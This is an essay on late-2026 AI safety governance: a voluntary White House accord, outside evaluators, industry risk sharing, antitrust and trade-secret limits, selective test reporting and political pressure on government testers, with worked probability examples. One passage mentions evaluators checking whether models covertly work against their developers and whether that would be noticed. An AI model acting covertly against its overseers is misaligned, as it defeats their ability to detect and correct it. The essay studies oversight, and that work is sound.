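On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies agreed to set up robust internal controls, hire an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and have a board committee evaluate the findings. According to IANS's *US AI primacy strategy faces oversight gap*, they also agreed to have an internal safety team, and the one-page document creates no enforceable federal requirement. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open the possibility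 of making these steps law later.

The accord has only just begun to take effect. Officials met the companies on 3 December and agreed on dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies are to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026. They are to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will aim to have a board committee review compliance by then.

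None of these steps requires a company to tell the others what its auditor finds, so six auditors could find the same weakness and each report it to a different board. An auditor hired by several companies could notice the pattern, but its contracts might prevent it from telling anyone. The accord could still spread practices without spreading evidence about them. Arnold & Porter point out that voluntary commitments can shape expectations of reasonable conduct even for companies that did not sign, so lawyers may encourage other developers to copy the signatories' controls whether or not those controls work.

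The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September would see much more than an auditor who checks controls. OpenAI has since signed agreements with four outside organisations, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Depending on the evaluation, they can examine versions of a model from different stages of training, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible. Apollo Research will look at whether models covertly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice. METR will assess alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests, and Goodfire will analyse models during training.

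This division of work is a sensible response to the problem of correlated tests, since the four organisations use different methods and one is looking for what OpenAI's tests miss. METR could also connect the evidence from two rivals, because Anthropic had arranged in August for METR to review the incidents at Anthropic. OpenAI expects the evaluators to publish reports, but a report written months into a long project may come too late for a rival deciding whether to launch. The Associated Press also notes that the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them.

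### What developers share with one another

In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, signed a voluntary agreement to share information about risks. The forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* explains that the six member companies are taking part in a pilot in which they share three kinds of information: flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to steal a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. A test result showing dangerous hacking ability would presumably belong in the last category.

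Recipients can use what they learn only for safety and security, such as improving their own evaluations and safeguards. This limit addresses a problem from the race models, in which a company that hears of a rival's difficulty may rush to get ahead. The limit is hard to enforce because managers can't forget a rival's problem when they plan a launch. The forum reports that the first year led to concrete safety improvements across its members, but outsiders can't check how often companies shared bad results about their own models.

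In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, and both published their findings that August. Such testing is a good way to find blind spots, because the testers do not share the developer's assumptions. But the models were already on sale, so the tests could not influence the decisions to release them.

Kolt and colleagues propose that developers report safety test results, incidents, near misses and evidence of dangerous capabilities to governments, other developers and independent experts. Only governments would receive details of training runs and commercial plans. A developer would have to contribute information to receive any.

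Reciprocity gives followers more reason to join than it gives leaders. The first developer to reach a new level helps those behind it but gains nothing at that level, because nobody else has results to share. It may still join because it expects to be behind at some later level. The rule would also shut out companies that refuse to contribute, and they might keep drawing conclusions from launches alone. If these include developers of open-weight models, the pool's warnings would not reach companies that cannot recall a model once they release it.

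| Arrangement | What rivals can learn from it | Latest known position, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing under the June order | Assessments that agencies choose to share | Framework complete since August, but still unpublished in September |
| US centre (now CAISSI) | Guidance on incidents | No permanent leader and no published research in November |
| UK AI Security Institute | Published results on some models | Results out in 2026 for models from several rival companies |
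| White House accord | Nothing that companies must share with one another | First deadline on 31 December |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | Reports the evaluators publish | Four agreements signed, with reports still to come |
| Frontier Model Forum | Flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities | Six companies in the pilot, with government sharing still under discussion |

### Trade secrets and competition law

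Developers will object that testers could leak valuable information. Kolt and colleagues would send commercially sensitive details only to governments, but they concede that these details are hard to separate from safety information. A technique for making a model follow instructions, for instance, both reduces risk and improves the product.

A testing body could still be useful if it revealed only the number of passes and fails, without names or methods, which is all a developer needs in the release example. Leaving out names protects companies less when the pool is small. If two developers contribute and the total is one pass and one fail, each can work out the other's result. That may be acceptable, since a developer most needs to know about a rival's failed test.

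Antitrust law is another difficulty, because competitors that agree to delay their products may look like a cartel. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its legal arrangements to comply with that law, and its narrow list of topics probably helps. A government tester could reduce the risk further by giving each developer the pooled evidence and letting each decide alone, so that rivals never discuss release dates.

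Pooling evidence cannot replace an agreement to stop, however, because developers that decide separately still face competitive pressure. Suppose that five developers pool their tests, but the fear of losing customers makes each willing to launch at even odds of safety. Two passes out of five are then enough, and they launch at 37 percent of unsafe levels instead of 10 percent. This is still better than no pool, because a developer that accepts even odds and has only its own test would launch whatever the result.

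### Results that never reach the pool

A company may report only the tests its model passes. If the testing body knows that a developer has run a test, it can infer a fail from silence, since the developer would have reported a pass. Silence is much less informative if the body can't tell who has tested. Suppose half of the developers have not run the test and the others report only passes. Silence then raises the odds that a model is unsafe by a factor of only 1.4, compared with 3 for a reported fail.

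Medical researchers partly address the problem of unreported results by registering trials before they start. AI developers could likewise register planned tests with the testing body, so that a missing result would be noticeable. A company could still run tests informally first and register only those it expected to pass. The testing body can avoid this by testing models itself, which is a strong argument for giving it access to the models and not just to developers' reports.

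### Pressure on the tester

Former officials told the Associated Press that staff at the American centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the government could soften findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president might bring the centre more money and influence.

Even a suspicion of political interference would weaken the evidence from government tests. A pass from a test that is right 90 percent of the time normally has a likelihood ratio of 9. If developers think there is a one in four chance that officials would pass the model whatever the test found, the ratio falls to about 2.8, slightly below the ratio for a developer's own pass. A fail keeps its full weight if political pressure only pushes towards passing.

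The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a related concern about the June order, which has the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, with no outside check. It recommends that federally funded research centres, which do not depend on developers for money, assess the evaluation standards, while government agencies keep the final decision. This would take more time, but it would make it harder for one office to change a result unnoticed. Tests by a second government would also help. If the British institute published a fail on a model that American officials had passed, developers would at least know that the discrepancy needed explaining.

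### When everyone follows the official result

Official approval of a model could start a cascade. The Cyprus Mail reported that the US government approved GPT-5.6 in July after further tests and meetings. The June order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence or preclearance, so the approval was not based on a published standard. A rival might have concluded that any model of similar capability was acceptable, although officials had examined only one company's model with that company's safeguards.

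In the release example, if an accurate enough official result comes out before developers decide, they ignore their own tests. If the official test is right 90 percent of the time, the industry then launches at 90 percent of safe levels and 10 percent of unsafe ones.

Suppose instead that the body first collects five developers' independent results, adds its own and publishes the combined odds. The industry then launches at 95 percent of safe levels and 5 percent of unsafe ones. The official test is the same in both cases, but waiting for the developers' results halves the number of mistaken launches.

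Publishing odds instead of a pass-or-fail verdict would also let a developer that later found something new see how much evidence it had to outweigh. A bare pass doesn't show whether the model passed narrowly or easily, or which safeguards were in place. A rival would need to know the safeguards before applying the result to its own model.
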